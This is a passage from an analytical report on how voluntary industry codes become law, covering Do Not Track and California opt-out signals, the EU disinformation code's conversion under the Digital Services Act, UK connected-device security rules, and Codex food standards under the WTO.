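Voters extended the right in November 2020, and since 2023 it has also covered "sharing" data for advertising based on a person's activity across different businesses' sites. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle state allegations that included ignoring Global Privacy Control. Colorado, Connecticut and several other states also require businesses to honour such signals. From 1 January 2027 another California law will require browser makers to offer a setting that sends such a signal.

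| | Do Not Track (final W3C text) | Opt-out signals under California law |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Companies that choose to claim compliance | Businesses above certain thresholds for revenue or data |
| Whom it protects | Any user who sends the signal | California residents |
| What has to stop | Third parties combining data about a user from different sites | Selling personal information, or sharing it for advertising across sites |
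| What can continue | Billing, security, debugging and limits on repeated advertisements | A business's own collection, and work by contractors on its behalf |
| Penalty | None from W3C | Civil penalties for each violation |

California's rule has much more legal force than Do Not Track ever had, but their scope is harder to compare. The FTC wanted to limit collection by every company tracking consumers, while California mainly restricts what a business passes to others and exempts many small firms. But stopping a site from sharing data with an advertising network prevents much of the network's collection, and the rule can also cover data in a customer's account that is unrelated to the browser. California's rule probably requires more than the industry offered in 2012 and less than the FTC originally asked for.

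### The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights

The White House event that produced the Do Not Track pledge also launched the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a blueprint that listed seven rights over personal data. The Obama administration wanted companies and consumer groups to write voluntary codes that applied these rights to particular industries. *White House Announces Consumer Bill of Rights*, a law firm's 2012 summary, explains that companies did not have to adopt a code, but the administration expected the FTC to be able to act against those that adopted one and then broke it, for deceiving consumers.

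Obama also promised to work with Congress to turn the principles into law. A 2015 draft bill would have let the FTC enforce them. Industry groups thought it would hold back innovation, while privacy advocates thought it was full of loopholes and objected that it would override stronger state laws. The bill found no sponsor in Congress and was never formally introduced, according to *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026).

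As with Do Not Track, both sides preferred no agreement to the compromise on offer. The advocates may have been right to reject it. California passed its privacy act three years later, and a weak federal law that overrode state rules might have prevented that. The failure of a bill can leave room for a stricter one, although nobody in 2015 could have counted on it.

### Whether government purchasing made the difference

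Liu contrasts the privacy blueprint with the Cybersecurity Framework, a guide to managing security risks written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. President Obama ordered the framework in 2013, and NIST published it in 2014 as voluntary guidance for companies that run critical infrastructure. A law passed the same year confirmed NIST's role but kept the framework voluntary.

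The framework became binding on federal agencies through existing rules. Each agency already had an official responsible for information security and an inspector general who audited it every year. In 2016 the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security reorganised the audit questions around the framework's five functions, so agencies were answering questions based on it before they had to use it. A 2017 executive order made the framework compulsory and gave agencies 90 days to report how they were applying it. The budget office could flag or cut the technology budgets of agencies that did badly.

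For agencies, this was clearly hardening. However, a later president could cancel the order with a signature, so the duty is less secure than one in a statute.

Liu argues that the framework succeeded because the government could enforce it through budgets and contracts, whereas it had no such hold over companies like Google and Facebook on privacy. Liu recommends using federal contracts in the same way to influence AI companies. But this explanation combines the government's power over its own agencies with its power as a customer. The president could bind agencies without buying anything from them, because they are part of the executive branch and depend on it for money. The government could also have ordered its own websites to honour Do Not Track, but that would not have changed how advertising networks behaved.

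Purchasing power is relevant only to private companies, and the evidence that it influenced them is weaker. Liu says that the framework spread from government contractors to the wider market, but gives no adoption figures. Companies also had other reasons to use it. Ohio, Utah and several other states give firms that follow recognised security standards a defence against lawsuits over data breaches. Companies lose money when attackers break in, so better security can benefit them directly, whereas an advertising company that honours Do Not Track loses revenue. The framework is still voluntary for most private operators of critical infrastructure, its original audience.

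California also made companies honour a privacy signal without being an important customer of theirs. So hardening did not require purchasing power, though purchasing power may be a useful substitute when a legislature will not act. A fair test of Liu's explanation would compare government contractors with similar companies that had no federal contracts, before and after 2017. If the contractors adopted the framework much faster, the explanation would be stronger.

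## Withdrawing before a code gains legal force: the EU disinformation code

The European Union's code on disinformation began as a purely voluntary code. On 1 July 2025 it became part of how the EU enforces one of its laws, a stage that Do Not Track never reached. That January, the largest online platforms had filed new lists of the measures they would follow, which together were nearly a third shorter than those of 2022.

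### From the 2018 code to the Digital Services Act

The European Commission initiated the first Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018. Reviewers, including the Commission itself, criticized it for being vague, lacking measurable objectives and having no independent checks on the platforms' claims, as Mündges and Park recount in *But did they really?* (2024). A much more detailed version followed in 2022, with 44 commitments divided into 128 measures. Commitment 27, for example, concerned an independent body that would decide which researchers could see sensitive platform data. Platforms had to report on each of its four measures: helping to set up the body, helping to fund it, sharing data through it and running pilot projects in the meantime.

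According to its preamble, the 2022 text was meant to become a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. The signatories asked the Commission and a board of national regulators to assess the code in October 2024, and both endorsed it on 13 February 2025, with effect from July (Hermanns, 2025, *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*). Signing is still optional, platforms choose which measures to accept, and any signatory can leave.

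### What changed in law

The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public debate, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The DSA leaves open what those steps should be for disinformation, and the code sets out detailed measures.

Since July 2025, the yearly audits that these companies must pay for also cover any commitments they have made under the code. If the auditor reaches a negative conclusion, the company has a month to act on the recommendations and report to the Commission.

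The Commission can also use the code as a benchmark when it judges whether a platform has done enough about its risks. A benchmark is much weaker than a presumption of conformity, under which a firm that follows a standard is presumed to have met its legal duty unless someone shows otherwise. Interface's think-tank brief *Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (2025) quotes the relevant recital, under which taking part in a code "should not in itself presume compliance". If a platform refuses the Commission's invitation to take part and gives no proper explanation, the Commission may count that against it.

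The non-profit group Democracy Reporting International, which signed the code in 2023, reads these rules as requiring platforms that decline a measure to prove that their alternative works at least as well. The recital does not go that far, because it concerns platforms that refuse to take part in a code. A platform that signs but accepts few of the measures has arguably not refused to take part.

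Penalties changed least. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the DSA, but not for breaking a commitment in a code. If signatories systematically fail to comply with a code, the Commission and the board may "invite" them to take action. To fine a platform, the Commission would have to find that the platform's measures against its risks were inadequate.

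The code therefore gained legal force mainly through outside checking. A platform that wanted to limit its legal exposure was probably safest staying a signatory but making few commitments.

### How much the platforms dropped

The Commission published the new lists on 22 January 2025. Democracy Reporting International's slide deck *Analysis of CoP Commitments* compares them with the 2022 lists for eleven services owned by Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. It counts one subscription each time a service accepts a measure. Four commitments are not divided into measures in the count, so each is treated as a single measure, for a total of 132. The maximum across all eleven services is therefore 1,452 subscriptions.

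| Part of the code | 2022 | January 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 73 | 26 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 105 | 47 | −55% |
| Access and support for researchers | 82 | 39 | −52% |
| Keeping advertising money from disinformation | 73 | 45 | −38% |
| Tools and education for users | 110 | 74 | −33% |
| Fake accounts and other manipulation | 47 | 42 | −11% |
| Running and monitoring the code (three sections) | 365 | 313 | −14% |
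| **Total** | **855** | **586** | **−31%** |

The total understates the decline, because many subscriptions concern meetings, reports and the code's website. Without those three administrative sections, subscriptions fell 44%, from 490 to 273. The administrative sections accounted for more than half of all subscriptions remaining in 2025.

Democracy Reporting International's fuller account, *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, has slightly different figures from the slides. The slides list 79 subscriptions for Google Advertising in 2022, including 23 in a section that has only 13 measures. The fuller account's figure of 69 is almost certainly right. LinkedIn's figure for 2025 appears as 47, 48 or 51 in different places. The totals from the fuller account's tables fall from 845 to 581, which is still a drop of 31%. The discrepancies are all in the administrative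 sections, so they do not affect the 44% figure.

Microsoft cut its subscriptions by more than half for each of its three services, including by 57% for Microsoft Advertising. Google's cuts ranged from 21% for Search to 39% for its advertising service, and TikTok's was 37%. Meta cut the least, by 14% for Facebook, 15% for Instagram and 9% each for WhatsApp and Messenger.

Like the invented example of ten commitments, this count gives every measure the same weight, although the losses were concentrated. Seven services had accepted fact-checking measures in 2022, but only Facebook, Instagram and TikTok still had any in 2025.

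### The platforms' reasons

LinkedIn dropped every fact-checking measure in the code as "not proportionate" to its risks. Yet in its own 2024 risk assessment, LinkedIn rated election misinformation as likely, critical in severity and a high risk overall, and listed work with outside fact-checkers among the ways it reduced that risk. It was apparently willing to use fact-checkers but not to commit to using them.

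LinkedIn also cited "auditing challenges", and complained that terms such as "media literacy" and "safe design practices" were too open to interpretation. Democracy Reporting International replied that the code specifies what to report under each commitment, so it should be easier to audit than the DSA's general duty to reduce risks. That is a fair comparison, but it does not help LinkedIn much, because the general duty applies to the company whether or not it stays in the code.

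Google said fact-checking measures were not a "relevant, pertinent and practicable" way for Search and YouTube to reduce disinformation. It said both services offered users other ways to judge accuracy, but did not list those ways on the form.

Google Advertising and TikTok each dropped all 24 of their political advertising measures because they did not allow political advertisements. A ban makes some of these measures pointless, such as labelling the advertisements, but not all of them. A company still has to decide what counts as political, and two of the commitments aimed at a common definition. Bans also need enforcing, and Democracy Reporting International had found political actors getting round TikTok's during elections in Romania. TikTok said it would try to continue publishing enforcement figures, a weaker commitment than the one it withdrew. Subscriptions in the slides still fell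 by 27% when these 48 measures are excluded.

Every platform dropped commitment 27, on an independent body for researchers, but the law may have taken over part of that body's work. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in the accounting firm KPMG's magazine Compact, describes rules of July 2025 that give approved researchers a route to non-public data. A count of the commitments platforms subscribe to would show a loss here even if researchers end up with better access.

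Some of the remaining promises were conditional. TikTok would keep its fact-checking measures only if similar services did the same, a condition that reflects the free-riding problem. Meta kept nearly all of its own but said it would review them in light of Mark Zuckerberg's announcement on 7 January 2025 that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. If Meta withdraws, TikTok is free to follow.

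### Whether the audits caused the cuts

According to Interface, the platforms' main argument was that conversion would expose them to legal risk from audits. LinkedIn's complaint and the timing of the withdrawals are consistent with this. Google (2025), responding to its audits under the DSA, objected that a service receives a negative overall opinion if it fails a single obligation, although its services had complied with 94% of their obligations. If auditors treat commitments in the same way, each extra measure a platform signs up to increases its risk of a negative opinion.

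But that can't have been the whole concern. Compact reports that in 2024 every audited service except Wikipedia received at least one negative conclusion, so another would seldom have changed the overall result. Answering each finding within a month was probably the bigger burden.

If platforms were avoiding audits they expected to fail, they should have dropped the measures they were complying with least. Mündges and Park had already found many candidates for dropping in the reports that platforms published in early 2023. Excluding Twitter, 49% of measures lacked complete written information and 58% lacked at least some of the required data. Instagram, for example, answered a question about teaching users to think critically by describing a campaign about privacy settings and screen time. *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025) rated reports on eight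 commitments for the first half of 2024.

| Company | Measures with incomplete written information, early 2023 | Commitments rated "low", first half of 2024 | Fall in subscriptions, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 54% | 8 of 8 | 55% |
| Meta | 52% | 2 of 8 | 13% |
| Google | 44% | 2 of 8 | 28% |
| TikTok | 43% | 0 of 8 | 37% |

Microsoft fits the prediction well, and so does commitment 27, which Botan and Meyer rated "low" for every company except TikTok. Google does not fit, because it earned their top rating for cooperating with fact-checkers and for using fact-checks in its services, then dropped the whole fact-checking chapter. TikTok had no low ratings but still made the second-largest cut, although its ban on political advertising accounts for more than half of that cut. Both studies mainly assessed how well companies reported, so an auditor who looked at conduct might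 have ranked the companies differently.

Audits also cannot explain the most complete withdrawal, because Twitter, now X, left the code in May 2023, two years before anyone was due to audit it. Elon Musk had bought the company the previous autumn, and its last report under the code was largely empty. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the Commission, warned that leaving would bring closer scrutiny of the company's compliance with EU law.

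Politics in the United States may also have contributed. Interface suggests that platforms withdrew partly to please Donald Trump's administration, and the new lists appeared two days after he returned to office. This might explain Google's retreat from fact-checking. But Meta, which had attacked fact-checking most publicly, kept most of its measures in Europe, while Microsoft cut about four times as large a share as Meta.

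The EU's code on illegal hate speech also became a DSA code of conduct in early 2025, amid the same American politics, and brought the same audits. Yet the European Commission's *First results published under revised code* lists seven very large services among the code's signatories, including YouTube, LinkedIn, TikTok and X. If the prospect of audits were enough to drive companies away from a code, X in particular should have stayed out of this one.

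The important difference is probably how much each code adds to existing law. Platforms already have legal duties to deal with illegal hate speech, so promising to do so adds relatively little to their obligations. Much disinformation is legal, and the disinformation code commits platforms to work that no other rule clearly requires. However, the signatories revised the hate-speech code before its conversion, so any loss of ambition could be in the wording and not show up in a count of signatures.

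The audits probably explain much of what Microsoft did, and why other companies dropped some promises they had never properly kept. They do not explain Google's withdrawal from fact-checking well. Apart from the audits, conversion also prompted every company to decide again what to promise. Any reason for leaving that had built up since 2022, whether a new owner, a new advertising policy or a new government in Washington, could then take effect at once. AI companies can reconsider their promises at any time because they write their own safety frameworks.

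Poor compliance before 2025 also means that platforms' conduct may have weakened less than their written commitments. Mündges and Park's figures cover the six sections on disinformation itself. If complete written information is a rough guide to compliance, platforms were keeping about 51% of their 490 subscriptions in those sections, or 250. They would now have to keep about 92% of the remaining 273 to match that number. Audits might raise compliance that far, but only if the auditors are demanding.

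### The first reports and audits

Fact-checkers saw little improvement in the platforms' reports for the second half of 2024. In *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), the European Fact-Checking Standards Network complained that companies that had ignored commitments for years were now formally abandoning them while still presenting themselves as signatories. Google had removed the fact-checks it used to display in search results. LinkedIn relied on one fact-checking partner for all of Europe. The network considered Meta's programme the best in many respects but doubted that it would last.

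The first reports since the conversion cover July to December 2025. The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026) states that Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok all filed them. According to Meta's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, the company was still using independent fact-checkers in the EU and still reviewing whether to continue. Inconsistent figures in Meta's report also show why outside checking is needed. One table lists more than 2,700 advertisements removed in Estonia under policies on health misinformation, fake behaviour and election interference, but a total of only "over 700" removed there for any reason. The figures for Germany have the same problem. Meta had updated that part of the report in June 2026.

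Parts of the code work. Its rapid response system lets outside groups alert platforms to threats during elections. Democracy Reporting International's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* reports that the group flagged 482 suspicious TikTok accounts around elections in Germany, Poland and Romania in 2025, and that TikTok removed 394 of them. New members are also still joining, although the addition of campaign groups does not restore commitments that platforms have dropped. *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA* (Torrente, 2026) reports that QuotaClimat, a climate-information group, signed in October 2026 at the Commission's invitation.

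Audits began covering the hate-speech code a year earlier than the disinformation code. Compact found that five of the hate-speech code's seven very large signatories included it in their 2025 audit reports. TikTok did not, and X gave no results for individual commitments. The disinformation code's first audits cover 2025–26. Companies were still publishing the audit reports when Scott and Jahangir (2026) wrote *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* on 1 December, so it is too early to judge how signatories did.

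In the wider DSA audits, the share of negative conclusions fell from 11% in 2024 to 6% in 2025, which could mean better compliance or more lenient auditors. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors at eight platforms handled one duty, on labelling influencers' paid posts. The auditors interpreted the duty differently and tested it with different rigour, but passed all eight platforms. In *The EU’s Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Jahangir, 2025), Stephan Mündges, by then at the fact-checkers' network, said that platforms had considerable "wiggle room" to set the benchmarks for their own audits.

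Platforms also choose their auditors. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, reached negative conclusions on matters that the Commission was investigating. X then hired another firm, while the other platforms kept theirs, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). But Pornhub kept FTI after failing its audit on protecting minors, and FTI failed it again on the same issue in 2026.

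Even a strict auditor can check only the commitments a company has signed. YouTube cannot fail an audit on fact-checking because it no longer has any commitments there. A platform that dropped the commitments it was meeting least well should score better than one that kept them. A high pass rate in the first audits would therefore mean little unless readers compared the audited commitments with those the companies signed in 2022.

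Only the Commission can address the commitments that platforms dropped, by using the full code as its benchmark and asking what each platform does instead. According to Interface, the Commission had not acted against any company over the code by November 2025. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the DSA, charging X €120 million over advertising transparency and misleading verification badges, not for leaving the code.

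## Choosing which commitments become law: security rules for connected devices in the UK

Under the disinformation code, each platform chose which commitments to carry into the legal phase. The UK government made that choice itself for internet-connected household devices, such as cameras, speakers, baby monitors and washing machines. Its voluntary code of 2018 contained 13 guidelines, and since 29 April 2024 the law has required parts of three of them.

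This is selective codification, in which a government makes part of a voluntary code compulsory and leaves the rest voluntary. It looks much like the invented industry that went from ten commitments to three, except that very few manufacturers had adopted the British code.

### From the code to a European standard

Many connected devices used to leave the factory with the same username and password, such as "admin, admin". In the Mirai attack of October 2016, attackers used basic weaknesses like this to take over large numbers of devices and flood internet services with traffic. That December the UK government began a review with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), its technical authority on computer security. The review led to the government's *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* (2018). "IoT" stands for "Internet of Things", meaning physical objects that connect to a network.

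The first three guidelines concern default passwords, reports of security flaws, and software updates. The other ten cover storing passwords and keys securely, encrypting communication, closing unnecessary entry points to attackers, checking software for tampering, protecting personal data, surviving outages, monitoring usage data for signs of attack, deleting personal data, making installation easy, and checking input data. The code describes outcomes and lets manufacturers decide how to reach them.

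The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) based a technical specification on the code in February 2019. In June 2020, within two years of the code's publication, ETSI published a full European standard, EN 303 645, with 13 groups of requirements that mirror all of the code's guidelines. The standard was not legally binding until a law referred to it.

Few manufacturers publicly promised to follow the code. The law's impact assessment, *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021), put the share that had publicly committed to the code's requirements at 1.8%. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which published the assessment, thought about 170 manufacturers were in scope, so 1.8% would be about three firms.

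### Why the government chose these three

The department consulted on legislation in May 2019. It preferred a rule that shops could sell only devices carrying a security label, even if the label was negative. The alternatives were to allow only devices that met the top three guidelines, or only devices with a label showing that they met all 13.

DCMS's *Government response to the "Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things (IoT)"* (2020) summarises the 60 replies. Some respondents pointed out that labels would leave insecure devices on sale. The department set the label aside and decided to make the top three guidelines a compulsory minimum. By 2021, its impact assessment had dropped the option covering all 13 guidelines and compared a voluntary label, a compulsory label and a compulsory minimum, all based on the top three.

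The main technical argument came from the NCSC. *PSTI (Product Security) regime*, a set of government slides published by the ITU, a United Nations agency, quotes the NCSC's view that the top three requirements would make the "most fundamental difference", were proportionate to the threat and applied to every device. The other ten could reduce the number of flaws in a device. But a device stays at high risk if nobody can report the remaining flaws and owners don't know whether it still receives updates. In that case, the NCSC thought, "the other requirements would make minimal difference".

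This is a good argument for starting with the three, but not for stopping there. The other ten were nearly worthless while manufacturers lacked a contact point and a stated update period, so their value should rise once manufacturers have both.

The ranking is fairly credible because it predates the consultation. The code put these three guidelines at the top in October 2018, seven months earlier, on the grounds that they would bring the largest benefits in the short term. So the department did not invent the ranking to justify a short law. The ranking was still an expert judgement based on little measurement. DCMS estimated that the compulsory minimum would bring a net benefit of £6.8 billion over ten years, within a range of £0.4 billion to £16.4 billion. It based the central figure on the assumption that the minimum would halve the number of cybercrime incidents. There is no matching estimate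 for all 13 guidelines, so the figure cannot show that three was the right number.

### How much of the three survived

Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022. The UK government set out the requirements the following September in regulations titled *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023). These requirements are narrower than the guidelines in some respects and more exact in others.

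| | 2018 code | Law since April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Unique to each device, with no reset to a universal default | Unique to each device or set by the user, and not easily guessable; does not apply while the device is in its factory default state |
| Reporting flaws | A public contact point, and timely action on reports | A public contact point, and stated times for acknowledging a report and giving progress updates |
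| Software updates | Devices that can receive updates, timely updates, and a published minimum update period with reasons | A published minimum update period, which the manufacturer cannot later shorten |

Only the password rule requires a change to the device. The government's slides class the other two as "organisational action", because a manufacturer complies by publishing information. The security requirements set no deadline for fixing reported flaws and no minimum update period, so a manufacturer that promised three months of updates and provided them would comply.

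The government expected buyers to encourage longer support by choosing devices that offered it. But the requirement to show the update period alongside a product's main characteristics applies only to websites the manufacturer controls. In a House of Lords debate (Hansard, *Grand Committee*, 2023), the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones quoted a complaint from the consumer group Which? that customers of big retailers such as Currys and Argos might never see the period. The minister, Viscount Camrose, replied that a statement of compliance giving the period has to accompany each product. That statement is less useful for choosing a device if the buyer first reads it after opening the box.

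In return, the three requirements became legally enforceable. The regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards, can order recalls and fine companies up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. However, manufacturers assess their own compliance and need no outside check before selling.

The law covers fewer practices than the code, but it binds far more firms. If 1.8% of manufacturers had committed to all 13 guidelines, commitments averaged about a quarter of a guideline per manufacturer. Each manufacturer now has a legal duty to meet three, even if in reduced form, so the requirements on the industry as a whole almost certainly rose.

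The UK government still expects device makers to follow the ten other guidelines. Its *Cyber security codes of practice* lists the 2018 code and the European standard alongside the Act. The danger is that manufacturers will follow only the three guidelines that became law, which one respondent to the 2019 consultation warned would be a "race to the bottom".

### The promise to add more

In the 2023 debate, Lord Clement-Jones read out the ten missing guidelines and said the regulations did not go far enough. Lord Bassam, speaking for Labour, called the chosen three "low-hanging fruit". Both cited research that Which? had published that morning on devices that collected more data than they needed, including a washing machine that asked for its owner's date of birth.

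Encryption shows the gap between the voluntary guidelines and the device regulations better than privacy does. A camera with a unique password, a contact point and a published update period can still send its video unencrypted without breaking the regulations. The guideline on personal data mostly told companies to obey data protection law, which binds them anyway.

The government answered that the three requirements were a first stage. In January 2020 DCMS wrote that it intended "to mandate further security requirements in the future". The commitment had weakened by September 2023, when Camrose told the Lords that there was not enough evidence "at this stage" to go beyond the three. He said the government wanted to see their effect first and would not hesitate to add more "if necessary". He also accepted that the three alone would not be enough for some kinds of device.

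Parliament has amended the regulations twice since they took effect but has not added any requirements. In February 2025 it exempted cars and some other vehicles, largely because they have their own security rules. In December 2025 it let manufacturers use Japanese and Singaporean security labels as proof of compliance. The UK government's guidance, *Regulations*, still listed three requirements in August 2026. The regulations still refer to the 2020 version of the European standard, although ETSI has since revised it.

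The Act lets ministers add requirements by regulation if Parliament approves, so the obstacle is not legal. The promise had no date and no test for when the evidence would be sufficient. The government does not have to publish its first review of the regulations until April 2029, but it has started an interim one. TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026) advertised an August 2026 meeting at which officials would ask businesses about costs, effects and how Britain should respond to new EU rules.

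### What manufacturers were doing before the deadline

The government commissioned a survey of manufacturers between November 2023 and April 2024, just before the law took effect. The results are in *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had taken over the policy. The researchers identified 394 manufacturers, of which 33 responded.

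| Requirement | Met for all products | Said it did not apply to them | Desk check of 70 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact point for reporting flaws | 58% (19) | 3% | 24 showed public evidence of it |
| Passwords | 52% (17) | 18% | 32 complied at least partly |
| Stated update period | 27% (9) | 21% | No clear information for 34 |

These figures are weak evidence about the industry. Even if the 33 firms had been a random sample, the true share with a contact point could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 73%. But some firms declined to take part because they feared the consequences of admitting they had broken the rules, so the sample was not random and the survey probably overstates compliance. Including firms that thought a requirement was irrelevant to them has the opposite effect, lowering the compliance figures. Without them, 63% met the password requirement and 35% met the one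 on updates.

The researchers then looked for public evidence on 70 companies. This method reveals little about passwords, which an outsider would have to test on the device. It works well for the contact point, because a contact that nobody can find is no use to someone trying to report a flaw. The researchers found that about a third of companies complied on this point, compared with 58% in the survey, and the lower figure is the better estimate.

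Manufacturers told the researchers that the requirements were generally straightforward, apart from the update period. They depend on suppliers around the world for components and software, so they found it hard to promise how long updates would last. For each requirement, at least 85% of manufacturers thought they were likely to comply by the deadline. If they were right, the law was about to cause a large change in a few months that the code had not caused in five years.

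### Whether the law changed behaviour

The record for the contact point is longer. Since 2018 the consultancy Copper Horse has checked which makers of popular devices around the world give security researchers a way to report flaws, and the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, publishes the results. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) contains the latest results. David Rogers, who co-wrote the report, also had a leading role in writing the 2018 code, so the researchers are not neutral about its value, but they publish the full data.

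| Year | Manufacturers with a disclosure policy | What happened that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | Code published (October) |
| 2019 | 13.3% | ETSI specification (February) |
| 2020 | 18.9% | European standard (June) |
| 2021 | 21.6% | UK bill introduced (November) |
| 2022 | 27.1% | Act passed (December) |
| 2023 | 24.0% | Regulations made (September) |
| 2024 | 35.6% | Law in force (April) |
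| 2025 | 40.5% | |

Copper Horse greatly expanded its sample in 2023, which lowered the share that year and made the 2024 jump, which looks like the effect of the law, seem bigger than it was. Measured from 2022, the share rose by an average of 4.5 percentage points a year, compared with 4.4 points a year between 2018 and 2022. Had the earlier trend continued, the 2025 figure would have been 40.2%.

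Manufacturers new to the sample still lower the average. Of the 68 added in 2025, only 16 (24%) had a policy, compared with 183 of the other 423 (43%).

The content of the policies is better evidence of a legal effect. British law requires a manufacturer to state whom to contact, when it will acknowledge a report, and when it will give updates. The share of manufacturers whose policies gave some information on timing more than doubled in 2024 and reached 27.7% in 2025. The European standard had included the same requirement since 2020, so the standard alone does not explain an increase four years later. Panesar and colleagues also found new policies that named the British Act or appeared in the legal compliance section of company websites, where a security researcher might not look.

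Comparing countries makes the picture less clear. The researchers checked the makers of the most popular devices at large retailers.

| Retailers in | Makers with a policy, 2024 | Makers with a policy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 73% | 86% |
| Continental Europe | 61% | 77% |
| United States | 45% | 78% |

The UK had the highest share in both years, but the biggest rise was in the United States, which had no equivalent law. The UK law may still have contributed to that rise, since a manufacturer usually has one website for many countries, and a policy written for the UK also serves American buyers. The samples also changed. At Walmart, for instance, the researchers checked 29 manufacturers in 2024 and 15 in 2025.

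The law probably caused much of the improvement in what policies contain and some of the increase in their number. The cause of the slow growth before 2024 is less clear. It could be the code, the standard, or device makers adopting a practice already common among large software companies. The expectation of a law may also have contributed, because the government announced in January 2020 that it planned to legislate.

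Some manufacturers still do not comply. Of the 15 checked on Amazon's UK site in 2025, more than a year after the law took effect, six had no policy. The global figure of 40.5% is not a compliance rate for Britain, because some of the manufacturers it covers may not sell there. Having a policy also does not guarantee a prompt response. Peloton, which makes exercise machines, answered only 11% of reports within the times its reporting service recommends.

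### The EU's longer list

The EU adopted its Cyber Resilience Act in October 2024. It covers almost all hardware and software products with a digital element, including the laptops and desktop computers that the British regulations mostly exclude. Its essential requirements include much of what Britain left voluntary.

| Guideline outside the UK regulations | Nearest requirement in the Cyber Resilience Act |
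|---|---|
| Store passwords and keys securely | Protect the confidentiality of stored data |
| Communicate securely | Protect data in transit, for example by encryption |
| Minimise exposed attack surfaces | Limit attack surfaces, including external interfaces |
| Ensure software integrity | Protect programs and settings against unauthorised changes |
| Protect personal data | Process only the data the product needs (partial match) |
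| Withstand outages | Keep essential functions available, including after an incident |
| Monitor usage data for anomalies | Record and monitor relevant internal activity |
| Make personal data easy to delete | Let users permanently remove their data and settings |
| Make installation and maintenance easy | Secure default settings and clear instructions (partial match) |
| Validate input data | None by name |

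Seven of the ten have a clear counterpart in the Act, and two have a partial one. The Act also goes further on the subjects that British law does cover. Manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities without delay, and must support a product for at least five years unless people are likely to use it for less time. However, the design requirements apply where the manufacturer's own risk assessment shows they are relevant, so their effect depends a good deal on how honestly companies assess their products.

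The Act takes effect in stages. The first major duty on manufacturers starts on 11 September 2026, when they must begin telling the authorities about vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. This is different from giving outside researchers a contact point, although the similar terms confused even some of the experts whom Panesar and colleagues consulted. The full list applies from 11 December 2027.

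Much of the practical detail will come from harmonised standards, which give companies that follow them a presumption of conformity. Panesar and colleagues criticise a draft on handling vulnerabilities because it would let companies use a general customer service address as the contact point, which has worked very badly for researchers. The draft also calls for someone to coordinate reports only "where appropriate". If those clauses survive, the EU could have more requirements than Britain but a weaker version of the one on vulnerability reporting, which is among the three they share.

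British buyers may benefit from the EU's list even if their own government never adds to its three requirements, because a manufacturer that sells a camera in both Paris and London has little reason to build a less secure version for London. The exceptions will be devices made for markets outside the EU, which a British law would have to cover directly.

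## How legal weight changes the writing of a standard: international food standards after 1995

Unlike the people now drafting the EU's harmonised standards for connected devices, who know that the law will rely on their text, the people who began writing international food standards did not expect this. Governments were free to ignore the food standards for three decades, until a trade agreement gave the standards legal weight in 1995. Governments then began to negotiate new ones differently.

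### Standards that governments could ignore

The Codex Alimentarius, Latin for "food code", is a collection of food standards, guidelines and codes of practice. Two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), created a commission to write it. The commission, usually called Codex, is supposed to protect consumers' health and ensure fair practices in the food trade. Thirty countries attended its first meeting in 1963 (Cahill, Wearne and Heilandt, *Sixty years of standard setting*).

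Government delegates draft each text in committees, and the full commission adopts it at the last of eight steps. Many of the standards are maximum residue limits, which cap how much of a pesticide or veterinary drug may remain in food. A separate panel of scientists, the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), assesses the risk from veterinary drugs.

Adoption did not oblige any government to do anything. Codex asked governments to report whether they accepted its standards, but few replied. When the Commission, which had 138 members, reviewed the replies received since its previous session, five countries had written about food standards and eight about pesticide limits (Codex Alimentarius Commission, 1991).

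Veggeland and Borgen (2002), in *Changing the Codex*, describe this early Codex as a "gentleman's club", a phrase they take from a Codex official. Delegates would let a standard pass even if they disliked it and their governments had no intention of applying it, since standards had so little effect. The consensus of those years is therefore weak evidence that governments agreed on what food safety required.

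Commercial interests were also present in Codex before the trade agreement took effect in 1995. Multinational Monitor (1993) published the complaint that Codex had "repeatedly favored commercial and industrial interests" over consumers.

### What the trade agreement changed

The World Trade Organization (WTO) began work on 1 January 1995. One of its founding treaties, the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, covers rules that protect human, animal or plant health and affect trade. For food safety, it names Codex as the source of international standards.

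Under the agreement, a country's rule is presumed lawful if it conforms to a Codex standard, which resembles the EU's presumption of conformity for harmonised standards. A country may set a stricter rule if it has a scientific justification, normally a risk assessment. If the evidence is insufficient, the country may act provisionally while it looks for more evidence.

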